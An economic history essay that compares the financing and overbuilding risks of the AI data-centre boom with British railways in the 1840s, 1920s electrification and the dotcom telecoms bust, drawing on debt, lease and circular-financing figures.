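The railways took in £3,470 for each mile of line in 1845 and £2,080 in 1850, a fall of 40%. Total revenue grew from £8.8 million to £13.8 million, but the network became 2.6 times as long. The 4,085 miles added in those years thus raised the industry's annual revenue by about £5 million, or £1,200 a mile, and cost around £35,000 a mile. The extra revenue was about 3.5% of the extra cost, before the companies had paid for coal, wages or repairs.

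The figure was better than £1,200 for the owners of the new lines, because some of their passengers had switched from other companies' lines. The BIS's model describes this gap between a company's return and the industry's. Duplication was only part of the problem. The best routes, such as London to Birmingham, already had railways by 1845, and many new lines served small towns. Trade was also weak for part of the period, and some lines had not been open long enough to build up traffic.

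Promoters had predicted much more revenue than this. They usually counted the coaches and carts on the local roads and assumed that a railway would multiply the traffic. The method had worked reasonably well in the 1830s, when a new line seldom had a competitor. In the 1840s two companies could count the same travellers and each expect to carry them.

In *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010), Odlyzko argues that investors could have discovered the problem in time. Reliable figures on railway traffic were available, and they showed that demand would be too low to generate the revenue all the new lines needed. Investors ignored these figures for several years, until the lines opened and revenue fell short.

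Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, takes a kinder view of the railway investors. He found that share prices reflected good forecasts of dividends in the near future, but not of later changes. He calls the investors short-sighted but rational, because they acted sensibly on what they expected.

Odlyzko and Campbell agree that the established railways were still paying high dividends in 1846, when most of the new lines were unfinished, so a correct forecast for the next year was little guide to what would happen once they opened. The London and North Western Railway paid 10% that year and about half as much in 1850. They differ on whether an ordinary investor should have been expected to add up the whole country's railway plans. The information was public, but every company had an interest in discussing only its own line.

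The kind of race the BIS describes cannot by itself explain how much railway shareholders lost. Rivalry helps explain why companies wanted so many lines, but for losses that large, investors must also have misjudged the total being built, as the shipowners in Greenwood and Hanson's study did.

By the 1860s the railways as a whole were earning roughly 4% a year on invested capital, more than government bonds paid but far less than promoters had promised. People who had bought shares near the bottom did well, while many who had bought in 1845 had already sold at a loss to meet calls for further payment on their shares.

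### What caused the crisis of 1847

The BIS includes the railway mania among the booms whose reversal caused a recession. Britain had a severe financial crisis in October 1847, but railway construction was then at its highest level ever. Construction fell only afterwards, so its fall cannot have set off the crisis.

Food played a large part. Potato blight and a poor grain harvest in 1846 forced Britain to import huge quantities of food, and it paid for much of this in gold. Wheat prices soared until May 1847, then roughly halved by September as a good harvest approached, which ruined merchants who had bought at the peak. Their failures spread to the banks that had lent to them.

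Credit policy made matters worse. Under an Act of 1844, the Bank of England could issue notes beyond a fixed amount only if it held gold to match. As gold left the country, the Bank had to restrict lending just as merchants were desperate to borrow. Critics also accused the Bank of keeping interest rates too low for too long and then raising them abruptly. The panic eased on 25 October, when the government allowed the Bank to exceed the limit if it charged at least 8% interest.

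A committee of the House of Commons investigated the crisis the following year. It named the bad harvest as the primary cause and listed others, including a shortage of cotton, too much credit in trade with Asia, and the diversion of capital from commerce to railways. Its members had reasons to favour some explanations over others, since Parliament had approved both the railways and the Act of 1844. But their account of the railways' role is plausible, because shareholders had to pay tens of millions of pounds in calls during 1847, which left less money for short-term loans to merchants.

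So the continuing railway boom contributed to the crisis, and its reversal contributed to the slow recovery. About 257,000 people were working on new lines in May 1847, but only about 59,000 were three years later. Losing that many jobs would have held back the economy, and shareholders who had lost money had less to spend. The BIS's statement is defensible for the weak years after 1847 but misleading about how they began.

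### What carries over to AI

Canals are a weak precedent for a race between AI companies, because governments built most of them and could tax the wealth they created, which a company cannot do. If a canal made farms more valuable, Indiana could collect more tax from them. If AI makes a law firm more productive, Microsoft can only charge the firm for the service, and competition limits how much.

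Railways are a closer match to AI, since rival companies built them and the established ones expanded partly to keep others out. They are the best evidence from either boom that rivalry can lead to duplicated investment. A second railway between two towns had no other use, and duplicate AI models are closer to this case than data centres are. A data centre can serve customers almost anywhere, including a competitor's, so overbuilding would lower the price of computing power before many data centres stood empty.

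In both booms, construction spending kept rising well after financial trouble began. Canal spending peaked three or four years after the panic of 1837, and railway spending peaked two years after share prices began to fall. Governments and companies had already signed contracts, and an unfinished canal or railway earned nothing. Record capital spending in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the danger has passed, and a fall in AI shares might not reduce construction for some time.

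Strong early revenue does not reliably predict the returns on later investment. Google and Microsoft are filling their data centres as fast as they open them, but the railways of 1845 also had plenty of passengers. The railways faced their test when thousands of miles of new line opened within a few years. The comparable test for AI will be whether customers pay enough for the capacity that the companies ordered in 2026 and will open later.

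The railways could pass that test because their track lasted. Traffic grew for decades after the shareholders of the 1840s took their losses, and later owners could carry it using the same cuttings, bridges and tunnels. Data centre buildings and power lines may also last long enough to meet later demand, but the chips will need replacing within a few years.

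## The electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but American factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity. The economist Paul David described the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when many economists wondered why computers had done so little for productivity. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares reached half roughly two decades later.

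In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Factory owners at first used electric motors to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel but left the factory much as it was. The bigger gain came later, when each machine got its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) argues that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output that industry got from each unit of labour and capital.

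Without overhead shafts, a factory could have a single storey, with machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could stop for repairs while the others carried on. But this layout usually required a new building. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes much of the delay to the fact that it did not pay to replace steam-powered factories that still worked. Electricity was also expensive until about 1914, when utilities' rates began to fall substantially in real terms.

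Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturers' output grew more than 5% a year faster than the labour and capital they used, compared with less than 1% a year over the previous three decades. Electricity was one reason for this. Employers also had a strong incentive to reorganise work, because mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial wages after 1920 bought 50–70% more than they had ten years earlier. Still, productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a shared cause.

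The investment boom of the 1920s came when electricity was already four decades old and the gains were arriving. The AI boom began within about a year of the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A company can try AI without putting up a new building, so it may not have to wait as long for gains as factory owners did with electricity. However, today's chips will last far less than 40 years.

### Utility holding companies and Insull's collapse

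An electric utility in the 1920s usually had a local monopoly, and in most states a commission regulated its rates. No company had to build a second power station in a town to stop a rival from taking its customers. The kind of race the BIS describes therefore explains little of the spending on power stations and lines.

The utilities' owners competed to buy other utilities through holding companies, which owned shares in the local utilities and sold their own shares and bonds to the public. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three quarters of the privately owned electricity industry. Some of this consolidation made economic sense, because a large power station connected to many towns produced cheaper electricity than a small one in each. David and Wright wrote that holding companies helped capital flow into these regional networks.

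The utility holding companies of the 1920s used a lot of debt. Suppose a local utility earns $10 million a year and owes $6 million in interest on its bonds. The remaining $4 million goes to a holding company, which owes $3 million in interest on its own bonds and has $1 million left for its shareholders. If the utility's earnings fall by 10%, the holding company's shareholders get nothing. If they fall by 20%, the holding company cannot pay its interest, although the utility still earns $2 million more than it owes in interest. Many holding companies belonged to other holding companies, which made the ones at the top even more vulnerable to a fall in earnings.

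Samuel Insull, Edison's former secretary, ran one of the largest utility groups from Chicago. In the late 1920s the Cleveland financier Cyrus Eaton bought large numbers of shares in Insull's companies. Insull feared losing control, so he set up two investment companies to hold enough shares to keep it, and in 1930 he bought Eaton's shares for $56 million. Most of the money came from loans, for which Insull's companies pledged shares in their own group as security. As share prices kept falling, the banks demanded more shares, until they held almost everything the investment companies owned. The main holding company, Middle West Utilities, collapsed in April 1932. Insull went to Greece, returned in 1934 to face charges of fraud and embezzlement, and was acquitted in three trials.

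Hundreds of thousands of people had bought shares and bonds in Insull's companies, and many of them lost their savings. Those who lost the most had invested in the holding companies that controlled the utilities. His main Chicago utilities stayed solvent and kept supplying power. Americans used only about 15% less electricity in 1932 than in 1929, while industrial production fell by almost half, so the power stations had been worth building.

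Rivalry contributed to Insull's collapse because he took on debt to keep Eaton out, much as the Midland Railway had paid to keep out the Great Western. But the contest did not produce duplicate power stations, so it is weak evidence about whether rivalry will produce too many data centres.

### Why the 1920s are the weakest of the four precedents

Electric utilities accounted for less than a tenth of the private fixed investment that the BIS used for its 1920s line. Housing, which had its own boom and bust, accounted for much more. American builders started about 937,000 homes in 1925 and about 509,000 in 1929, so the housing boom had ended well before the share-price crash.

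Total investment is a poor measure of how much electrification was going on. Factories needed new buildings to get the most from electricity, so some of their investment was part of electrification, which lends the BIS's choice some support. But David and Wright found that electrification also saved capital. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts or walls strong enough to hold them, and they got more output from the same machines. Capital per unit of output fell in all but two of 17 industry groups during the 1920s.

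#### Whether investors overvalued new technology

Share prices in 1929 are also weaker evidence of excitement about technology than one might expect. In *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, Nicholas (2008) used data from 1910 to 1939 to show that investors valued companies' patents much more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and that they paid attention to the quality of the inventions. He concluded that innovation was an important cause of the rise in share prices in the late 1920s. He also found no significant fall in the value of patents relative to physical assets, such as factories, after the crash. If investors had simply been carried away by new inventions, one would expect patents to have lost the most value.

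This does not rule out a bubble in the whole market. If investors had overvalued patents and factories by the same proportion, the crash would have left their relative values unchanged. Eugene White argued for a bubble in *The Stock Market Boom and Crash of 1929 Revisited* (1990). Share prices rose much faster than dividends from early 1928, and some of the favourite companies were in new industries, where investors had little information for estimating future profits. Lenders also charged high interest on loans to buy shares, even though the shares secured the loans, which suggests that lenders expected prices to fall.

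In *The New York Stock Market in the 1920s and 1930s*, White and Peter Rappoport later looked for signs of a fad in the prices of individual shares. They reported that shares moved together more than the companies' prospects could explain, and that this pattern became significantly stronger during the boom. That is consistent with crowd psychology, but the pattern existed before the boom too. *The Great Crash of 1929* (2019), a review of the research 90 years after the crash, left open whether the boom was a bubble because economists have no rigorous definition of one.

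I think Nicholas and White can both be right. Investors may have correctly identified the most innovative companies and still paid too much for shares in general. If so, an AI investor could be right about which companies have the best technology and still lose money.

#### What made the Depression so deep

The American economy began to shrink in August 1929, two months before the crash, as noted in the newsletter Capital Gains. A reversal in investment may have contributed to that downturn, but most economists attribute the depth of the Depression mainly to problems with money and banking. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz made the best-known case for this in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963). The money supply fell by about a third between 1929 and 1933, as thousands of banks failed and the Federal Reserve did too little to stop it. Later research added the gold standard as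 a cause, because it spread the damage between countries and discouraged central banks from responding.

Other economists give more weight to consumer spending. Peter Temin argued in the 1970s that an unexplained fall in consumption came first. Christina Romer found in 1990 that the crash made people so uncertain about their incomes that they put off buying cars and other durable goods. Her explanation is the most relevant to AI, since American households now hold so much of their wealth in shares. Neither Temin nor Romer blamed the Depression on the overbuilding of power stations.

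### Internet shares and telecoms networks

The dotcom boom is a much better precedent than the 1920s, but it was two booms at once, one in the shares of internet companies and the other in the construction of telecoms networks.

The Nasdaq index, which contained most of the internet companies, rose from about 750 at the start of 1995 to 5,049 in March 2000. By October 2002 it had fallen by 78%, to 1,114. Many internet companies had spent their money on advertising, staff and software, and most had raised it by selling shares. When one failed, its shareholders lost their money, but it seldom owed enough to make a bank fail.

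Some dotcom companies thought they were in a race. Webvan, which delivered groceries, signed a $1 billion contract in 1999 for warehouses in about two dozen cities, before it had shown that it could make a profit in one. Its managers wanted to establish it in each city before any competitor. It went bankrupt in July 2001.

Investors made such plans easy to finance. In *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, Haddad, Ho and Loualiche used more than a million patents to compare stock market valuations of innovation during bubbles with later results. An innovation raised its owner's share price by 40% more than later results justified. It also reduced competitors' profits, but their share prices barely moved. If investors behave this way, every company in a race can look valuable at once, even though some of the companies' expected profits can only come from one another.

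Telecoms companies borrowed much of the money they spent on trenches, cables and switching equipment. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let local, long-distance and cable television companies enter each other's markets and required the local telephone monopolies to lease parts of their networks to newcomers. Hundreds of new carriers appeared. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They argue that changes in technology and regulation made the market very hard to forecast, and that the forecasts were highly inaccurate.

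Annual capital spending by American telecoms companies roughly doubled between 1996 and 2000, to more than $100 billion, and then fell by about half. In July 2002 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told a Senate committee that the industry had nearly $1 trillion of debt. It had lost about $2 trillion in stock market value and nearly 500,000 jobs in two years.

The BIS's line for the dotcom boom measures neither of these booms very well, because it covers IT spending by all businesses, many of which replaced old systems in 1998 and 1999 for fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. It also excludes structures, including the trenches that telecoms companies dug.

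Aldasoro and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that companies that used information technology did almost all of the spending in the 1990s boom, whereas the companies that produce it are driving the AI boom. A bank that bought computers in 1998 could use them immediately in a business that already had customers, but a hyperscaler that builds a data centre has to find someone to pay for using it. AI spending is also concentrated in a few companies, so the total could fall a lot if two or three of them changed their plans.

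The telecoms carriers were in much the same position as the hyperscalers. They bought equipment from suppliers such as Lucent and Cisco and hoped to sell the capacity to other businesses. Their spending is therefore a closer match for the AI boom than the broad series in the BIS chart.

### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

Telecoms executives often justified their building plans by saying that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. A US Department of Commerce paper of April 1998 repeated an estimate that traffic doubled every 100 days, according to an email from Andrew Odlyzko quoted by Mauch (2010). The estimate came from UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers and part of WorldCom, which was building one of the national networks.

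The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days had been true for a short time in 1995 and 1996. Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratory, explained in *Internet growth* that traffic roughly doubled each year after that. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows almost 2,000-fold, compared with eightfold if it doubles every year.

Anyone could have checked the claim with simple arithmetic. Internet traffic in the United States was about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months until the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

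Executives were still repeating the claim in late 2000. James Crowe, the head of a new carrier called Level 3, cited it to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand in the next few years. Odlyzko acknowledged that his evidence was often circumstantial, because most internet companies kept their traffic figures secret. But several consulting firms had also estimated much slower growth than was popularly claimed.

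Odlyzko suggested that a false forecast made racing look sensible during the dotcom boom. People who believed the internet was growing 16-fold each year might think that the first company in a market would have an unbeatable advantage and that no price was too high to be first. In a later paper, *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences* (2010), he called gullibility the principal cause of bubbles. On that view, better information would have prevented most of the overbuilding, but it would not stop the kind of race Rungcharoenkitkul models.

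Each hyperscaler can measure how much its own data centres are used, but if it assumed the wrong growth rate, the error would still compound each year, as it did for fibre.

#### How much of the fibre was in use

Estimates in the American press in 2001 and 2002 put the share of long-distance fibre in use at less than 3%. Most of the cost of a network was in digging the trench and getting permission to dig it, and extra fibre was cheap to add while the trench was open. The low share in use therefore did not mean that almost all the investment was wasted.

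Suppose a carrier spends $100,000 a mile on a trench and $500 a mile on each strand of fibre. With 100 strands, it spends $150,000 a mile. If it ends up using only three strands, 97% of its fibre is idle. Laying only those three would have cost $101,500 a mile, so about a third of its money was wasted. It also has spare fibre if demand grows. These prices are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever the trench costs much more than the fibre.

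Companies that carried traffic also wanted spare capacity, because full networks are slow. Odlyzko used the Swiss academic network as an example. Its traffic from the United States grew by 88% a year between 1996 and early 2001, but the network increased the link's capacity by 165% a year because capacity was getting cheaper and users wanted faster responses.

Idle AI chips are a more serious problem, because they make up much of a data centre's cost and do not keep their value the way spare fibre can.

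### Whether carriers built too many national networks

Christiaan Hogendorn, an economist at Wesleyan University, carried out the most direct test of whether a race caused overbuilding in any of the four booms. In *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (2004), Hogendorn used company reports, press releases and network maps to identify which carriers had built their own long-distance routes and which were using someone else's.

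Many carriers had bought rights, typically for 20 years, to use space in another company's ducts or strands of its fibre, and some had swapped these rights with each other. This let a carrier advertise a national network without digging many trenches. In 2001, Dynegy claimed a 16,000-mile network but owned none of it.

The table shows how much this affected the size of the industry. The last two columns give the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration as the carriers' market shares, measured in route miles.

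| Year | Miles that carriers said they had | Miles they owned | Equal-sized companies, all miles | Equal-sized companies, owned miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 104,444 | 100,943 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 1998 | 190,311 | 140,409 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| 2001 | 396,125 | 210,516 | 14.8 | 8.1 |

By 2001, telecom carriers claimed to have 19 national networks. The network mileage they reported had almost quadrupled in five years, but the mileage they owned had only doubled. Industry revenue grew by 27% after inflation over the same period, so even the owned networks grew much faster than sales.

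Hogendorn then tested whether companies had built early to keep rivals out. He used a method that the economists Richard Gilbert and Marvin Lieberman had developed for the chemical industry. If building early works, a company should become less likely to expand when its rivals expand, and changes in its own market share should make no difference. If companies are only trying to keep their usual share of a growing market, they should expand when their rivals do, and also after they have lost market share.

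When shared miles were included, the results mostly fitted a race. Small carriers were more likely to expand when their rivals did, while the largest were less likely to, as if the small carriers had pre-empted them. Changes in market share had no clear effect. For owned miles alone, changes in market share did matter, and the model of a pure race fitted the data badly in three of four versions of the test. Hogendorn concluded that only the swapping and leasing had been excessive, and that physical building had been fairly moderate. In a later version of the paper, Hogendorn (2006) said more firmly that there was no evidence of strategic behaviour in owned miles.

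I would take Hogendorn's test as weak evidence against a race to build trenches, and would rely more on his figures for who owned what. In the 2004 results, large carriers' tendency to hold back when others expanded was statistically significant in three of the four versions for owned miles, but in only one for all miles. The effect of changes in market share on owned miles also switched direction depending on how large an expansion had to be to count. Hogendorn had only about 100 observations, each covering one company in one year.

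Those figures also exclude regional and local networks, which contained most of the country's fibre, because Hogendorn studied national ones. In cities, people could sometimes see the duplication from the street. "Each telecommunications company was laying fiber next to what was put there last month," a consultant in the Washington area told Gerena, who wrote about the industry for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The mayor of Washington eventually imposed a moratorium on digging.

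Carriers shared routes, which explains how investors could lose so much even though the trenches were not wildly excessive. Nineteen carriers competed on about eight companies' worth of national routes, and prices fell. Hogendorn wrote that almost all the national carriers were in bankruptcy in 2002, although AT&T, Sprint, Qwest and Level 3 avoided it. A carrier that only leased its routes could disappear, whereas a bankrupt American railroad in the 19th century usually shed some of its debt and went on competing on the same track.

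AI labs share equipment in a similar way when they rent from the same hyperscaler, so if one lab fails, another may be able to use the computing power the first had rented. Renting also lets a lab enter the market without building its own data centers, which makes it harder for the leaders to keep prices high.

### Equipment suppliers that lent to their customers

Many of the new carriers had little revenue, and the companies that sold them equipment lent them money to buy it, a practice called vendor financing. By 2000, Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, and its Canadian competitor Nortel had promised about $3 billion.

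The practice made sales look better than they were. For example, a supplier might lend a carrier $100 million to buy equipment that cost the supplier $60 million to make. The supplier reports $100 million of revenue and $40 million of profit, but so far it has only spent money. If the carrier fails after repaying $20 million, the supplier has lost $40 million. It has also lost a customer, probably when its other customers are cutting their orders.

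In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a carrier that connected offices by radio. In April 2001 it refused to lend any more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy within weeks, owing Lucent about $700 million. Lucent's share price fell from more than $80 in December 1999 to less than $1 in 2002.

Rivalry between suppliers is a good explanation for these loans. A carrier that could not borrow from Lucent might borrow from Nortel and buy Nortel's equipment instead, so each supplier had a reason to accept worse borrowers. Their lending then helped finance the race to build networks. In the AI boom, chip makers and hyperscalers more often take stakes in their customers than lend to them, and their finances are much stronger than Lucent's were.

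Some carriers also used swaps to inflate their revenue. If two carriers each sold the other $50 million of network capacity, both could report a sale, although neither was any better off. Qwest later had to remove nearly $1 billion of swap revenue from its accounts. WorldCom went further and hid ordinary running costs by recording them as investment. Its bankruptcy in July 2002 was then the largest in American history. False accounts probably prolonged the boom, because rivals tried to match the reported profits.

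### The recession of 2001 and the cheap fibre

The dotcom boom fits the BIS's account of how booms end better than the other three. Share prices began to fall in March 2000, businesses cut their spending on equipment over the following year, and a recession lasted from March to November 2001. The fall in investment came early enough to have caused the recession, which was not true of canals in 1837 or British railways in 1847. Higher interest rates in 2000 and the attacks of 11 September 2001 also contributed to the recession.

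The recession was one of the mildest since the Second World War. The economy grew by about 4% in 2000 and about 1% in 2001. The fast growth in 2000 helps explain why such a mild recession was the sharpest slowdown in the January comparison by Aldasoro and colleagues.

The dotcom bust did much less damage than the crash that began in 1929, although the Nasdaq fell by 78%, not far short of the Dow Jones index's earlier fall of 89%. One reason is that Nasdaq companies were only part of the stock market, whereas the earlier crash hit nearly all shares. The Federal Reserve also cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and the banks stayed sound despite their losses on telecoms loans. The damage from an AI bust could likewise vary widely with the condition of the banks and how far central banks were able to cut interest rates.

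The people who paid for the networks seldom benefited from them. Tyco, an American conglomerate, spent more than $2 billion on a worldwide undersea cable network and agreed in 2004 to sell it to an Indian company, VSNL, for $130 million. VSNL could then charge much less than Tyco would have needed to recover its costs. Google bought unused fibre cheaply in the same decade, and companies such as YouTube and Netflix could send video to millions of homes at prices that would have bankrupted them in 1998, which also benefited their customers. Shareholders, bondholders, suppliers and laid-off telecoms workers bore the losses.

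The electronics at the ends of the cables soon became obsolete, but the cables and ducts lasted. Lumen, which now owns the former Level 3 and Qwest networks, announced $5 billion in new contracts in August 2024, mainly because technology companies needed to connect their AI data centres.

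## How the AI build-out is financed and what would be left after a bust

Unlike many telecoms carriers of the 1990s, hyperscalers entered the AI boom with very profitable businesses and, as Aldasoro and colleagues noted in January 2026, substantially less debt than other American companies. At first they paid for their data centres mostly from those businesses' earnings.

By the autumn of 2026, some of the companies building AI infrastructure could no longer cover their capital expenditure with cash from their operations. The usual measure of this is free cash flow, which is operating cash minus capital expenditure. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the third quarter, while it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, a shortfall of about $35 billion. Alphabet's shortfall was $9.1 billion,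 and Moltzen put Oracle's at $5.4 billion.

Alphabet can report a large profit in a quarter when it spends more cash than it takes in, because it pays for servers when it buys them but spreads their cost over several years in its accounts. These companies are covering the cash shortfall by issuing bonds.

### How much AI companies have borrowed

In their July bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues reported OECD figures for bonds issued by AI companies. The US Federal Reserve published a broader count in November, which Lichtenberg (2026) described in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026) gives a narrower count, covering only hyperscalers and data-centre developers.

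| Measure, in billions of dollars | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds issued by AI companies | 79 in 2023 | 243 in 2025 |
| Debt issued for advanced computing | 130 in 2023 | more than 680 in 2026, to October |
| Bonds issued by hyperscalers and data-centre developers | about 60 in 2025, to October | almost 368 in 2026, to October |
| Private credit loans outstanding to AI companies | near zero in 2016 | about 200 in 2025 |

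The rows do not form one series. It would be wrong to conclude that AI borrowing went from $243 billion in 2025 to $680 billion in 2026, because the Federal Reserve counted more kinds of debt than the OECD did. Even its total leaves out some private placements, as EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains. But each count has risen steeply. By the Federal Reserve's measure, advanced computing accounted for less than 6% of the investment-grade bonds that non-financial companies issued in 2023 and about 31% in 2026. (Investment-grade borrowers are those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default.)

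Lenders are charging these companies different rates. On bonds sold in the autumn, Microsoft pays 6.15% interest, Meta 7.35% and Oracle 8.65%. Investors can also buy insurance against a default, and Moltzen gave the prices at the end of November for insuring $10 million of debt for five years. If there is no default, the insurance costs about $0.7 million in total for Nvidia, $1.5 million for Oracle and $4.8 million for CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips and computing power). In July 2024, a buyer of insurance on Oracle had received $260,000 up front. These prices overstate the chance of default because they include a reward for bearing risk, but they can be used to rank the borrowers, and CoreWeave is by far the weakest of the three.

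The borrowing looks less worrying when compared with the companies' earnings. 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建* (2026) reports that hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion. The added debt is only slightly more than one year of the added earnings, which would not usually worry a lender. The article also gives a forecast in which free cash flow falls to a low of minus $200 billion in 2027 and then recovers, but this depends on earnings growing by 30% a year until 2029. This measure of earnings also leaves out depreciation, the cost of equipment wearing out, which is one of the largest costs for a company that has to replace its chips every few years.

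### Private credit

Private credit consists of loans that investment funds make directly to companies. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI companies' share of these loans had grown from less than 1% to almost 8%. The average loan to an AI company was $169 million, nearly twice the average for other borrowers. AI companies paid almost the same interest, at 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers.

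Lenders were charging AI companies ordinary interest rates while shareholders were paying for extraordinary growth. The two prices can be consistent, although some saw a contradiction and concluded that either the lenders were underestimating the danger or the shareholders were overestimating the profits. A shareholder's gains have no limit if a company succeeds, while a lender gets back only the loan and the interest. A company with a small chance of enormous profits and an average chance of failure should therefore have expensive shares and an ordinary interest rate.

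AI made up only about 5% of the average fund's lending, a share that Aldasoro and colleagues called modest. Some funds may be heavily exposed, however. About a fifth of funds lend to AI companies, and if the rest hold no AI loans, AI must make up about a quarter of lending, on average, at the funds that do. The true figure is probably lower, because the fifth seems to count only funds that made a new AI loan in a given quarter, and others may still hold old ones.

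The category also includes companies that the data provider classes as "Big Data" or "Cloud Tech". In June the BIS used an even wider category, writing that direct lending funds had quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. Many of those borrowers sell software. A fund that has lent to both data centres and software companies could lose money on the data centres if AI disappoints, and on the software companies if AI replaces their products. Shares of companies that sell software by subscription already fell in February 2026 because of fears about AI.

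### One circular deal, step by step

Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, traces a well-known example of circular financing through Nvidia, CoreWeave and OpenAI.

1. Nvidia took a stake of about 7% in CoreWeave, worth around $3 billion in June 2025.
2. CoreWeave bought at least 250,000 Nvidia chips at about $30,000 each. Nvidia recorded some $7.5 billion of revenue.
3. OpenAI signed contracts to buy $22.4 billion of computing power from CoreWeave, which records the revenue as it supplies the service. In the meantime, the contracts help it to borrow.
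4. Nvidia also invested in OpenAI. It joined a $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 and announced a $100 billion commitment in September 2025. OpenAI can use money of this kind to pay CoreWeave, and CoreWeave can use its income to buy more chips.

Kshirsagar wrote that essentially all the money Nvidia invested in CoreWeave had come back as revenue, but his figures are at least as strong evidence that outsiders financed most of Nvidia's chip sales to CoreWeave. The $3 billion is what the stake was worth, not what Nvidia paid for it. Even if Nvidia had paid that much, CoreWeave would have had to find at least $4.5 billion elsewhere to buy the chips.

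Like Lucent's loans to its customers in the 1990s, Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave helps to pay for the supplier's own sales, so revenue is a less reliable sign of demand. CoreWeave never has to repay the stake and cannot go bankrupt for failing to pay Nvidia a dividend, whereas Winstar owed Lucent money that it did not have. But if a customer fails, a supplier that holds shares is paid last and will probably lose its whole investment.

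Some chip makers have gone further than buying stakes and guarantee that chips pledged as loan collateral will keep a certain value, according to 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*, an account of the Federal Reserve's report. If the borrower defaults and the chips sell for less, the chip maker pays the lender the difference. This is much closer to what Lucent did. The chip maker would have to pay when chip prices had fallen, which is also when its sales would be weakest.

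Kshirsagar compared Lucent's promised financing, which was 24% of its revenue, with about $110 billion of investments and commitments by Nvidia, which was 67% of its revenue. Nvidia's commitment to OpenAI accounted for $100 billion of that total. Without it, Nvidia's figure would be about 6%, so the comparison depends almost entirely on how much of the $100 billion Nvidia actually invests.

The BIS charted the sector's announced commitments as of April 2026, splitting them into circular and arm's-length deals. The chart has separate bars for AI labs, hyperscalers and chip makers, on a scale that runs to $800 billion. The commitments are spread over several years, so they are not annual revenue. Adding the bars together would count some deals twice, because OpenAI's promise to buy computing power is spending for OpenAI and revenue for its supplier. The BIS concluded that circular deals and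 leased data centres together make up a "sizeable share" of the sector's financing and future revenue.

### Leased data centres and exit clauses

Hyperscalers increasingly rent data centres that other companies build for them. The developer borrows, using the hyperscaler's promise of rent to reassure lenders, and the loan does not appear among the hyperscaler's debts.

The credit rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion of future data-centre rent at the five largest hyperscalers at the end of 2025, Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun. By mid-2026 the Federal Reserve put leases that had not yet begun at more than $1 trillion for a group of seven companies that includes Nvidia and Broadcom. It found that the seven had more than another $2 trillion in guarantees and in contracts that require payment even if the company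 doesn't use what it ordered. Their ordinary debt should exceed $800 billion by the end of the year.

These sums cannot simply be added to the debt, because they are totals of payments that may stretch over many years. Rent of $100 million a year for 15 years adds up to $1.5 billion but is worth only about $0.9 billion today at 7% interest. A guarantee may never require any payment. Still, leases that have been signed but not started are like the calls on railway shares in the 1840s in that the commitment is easy to make during the boom, but the payments fall due later, when new capacity is opening everywhere at once. The hyperscalers are far more likely to be able to pay than the railway shareholders were.

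Hyperscalers may not always have to pay rent for the full term, because many leases contain exit clauses. In a hypothetical example, a developer borrows $1 billion for a data centre, and a hyperscaler signs a 20-year lease that it may leave after five years. To make lenders accept this, the hyperscaler guarantees that the building will be worth at least $700 million if it leaves. Demand then disappoints, the hyperscaler leaves, and the building sells for $500 million. The hyperscaler pays the $200 million shortfall, so the lenders get $700 million back. If the developer had repaid none of the loan, the lenders lose $300 million, even though the tenant was one of the richest companies in the world.

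The parties to the arrangement share the loss, in proportions that depend on terms few outsiders have seen. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in November that this makes panic selling worse, "as it is hard to know where risk resides".

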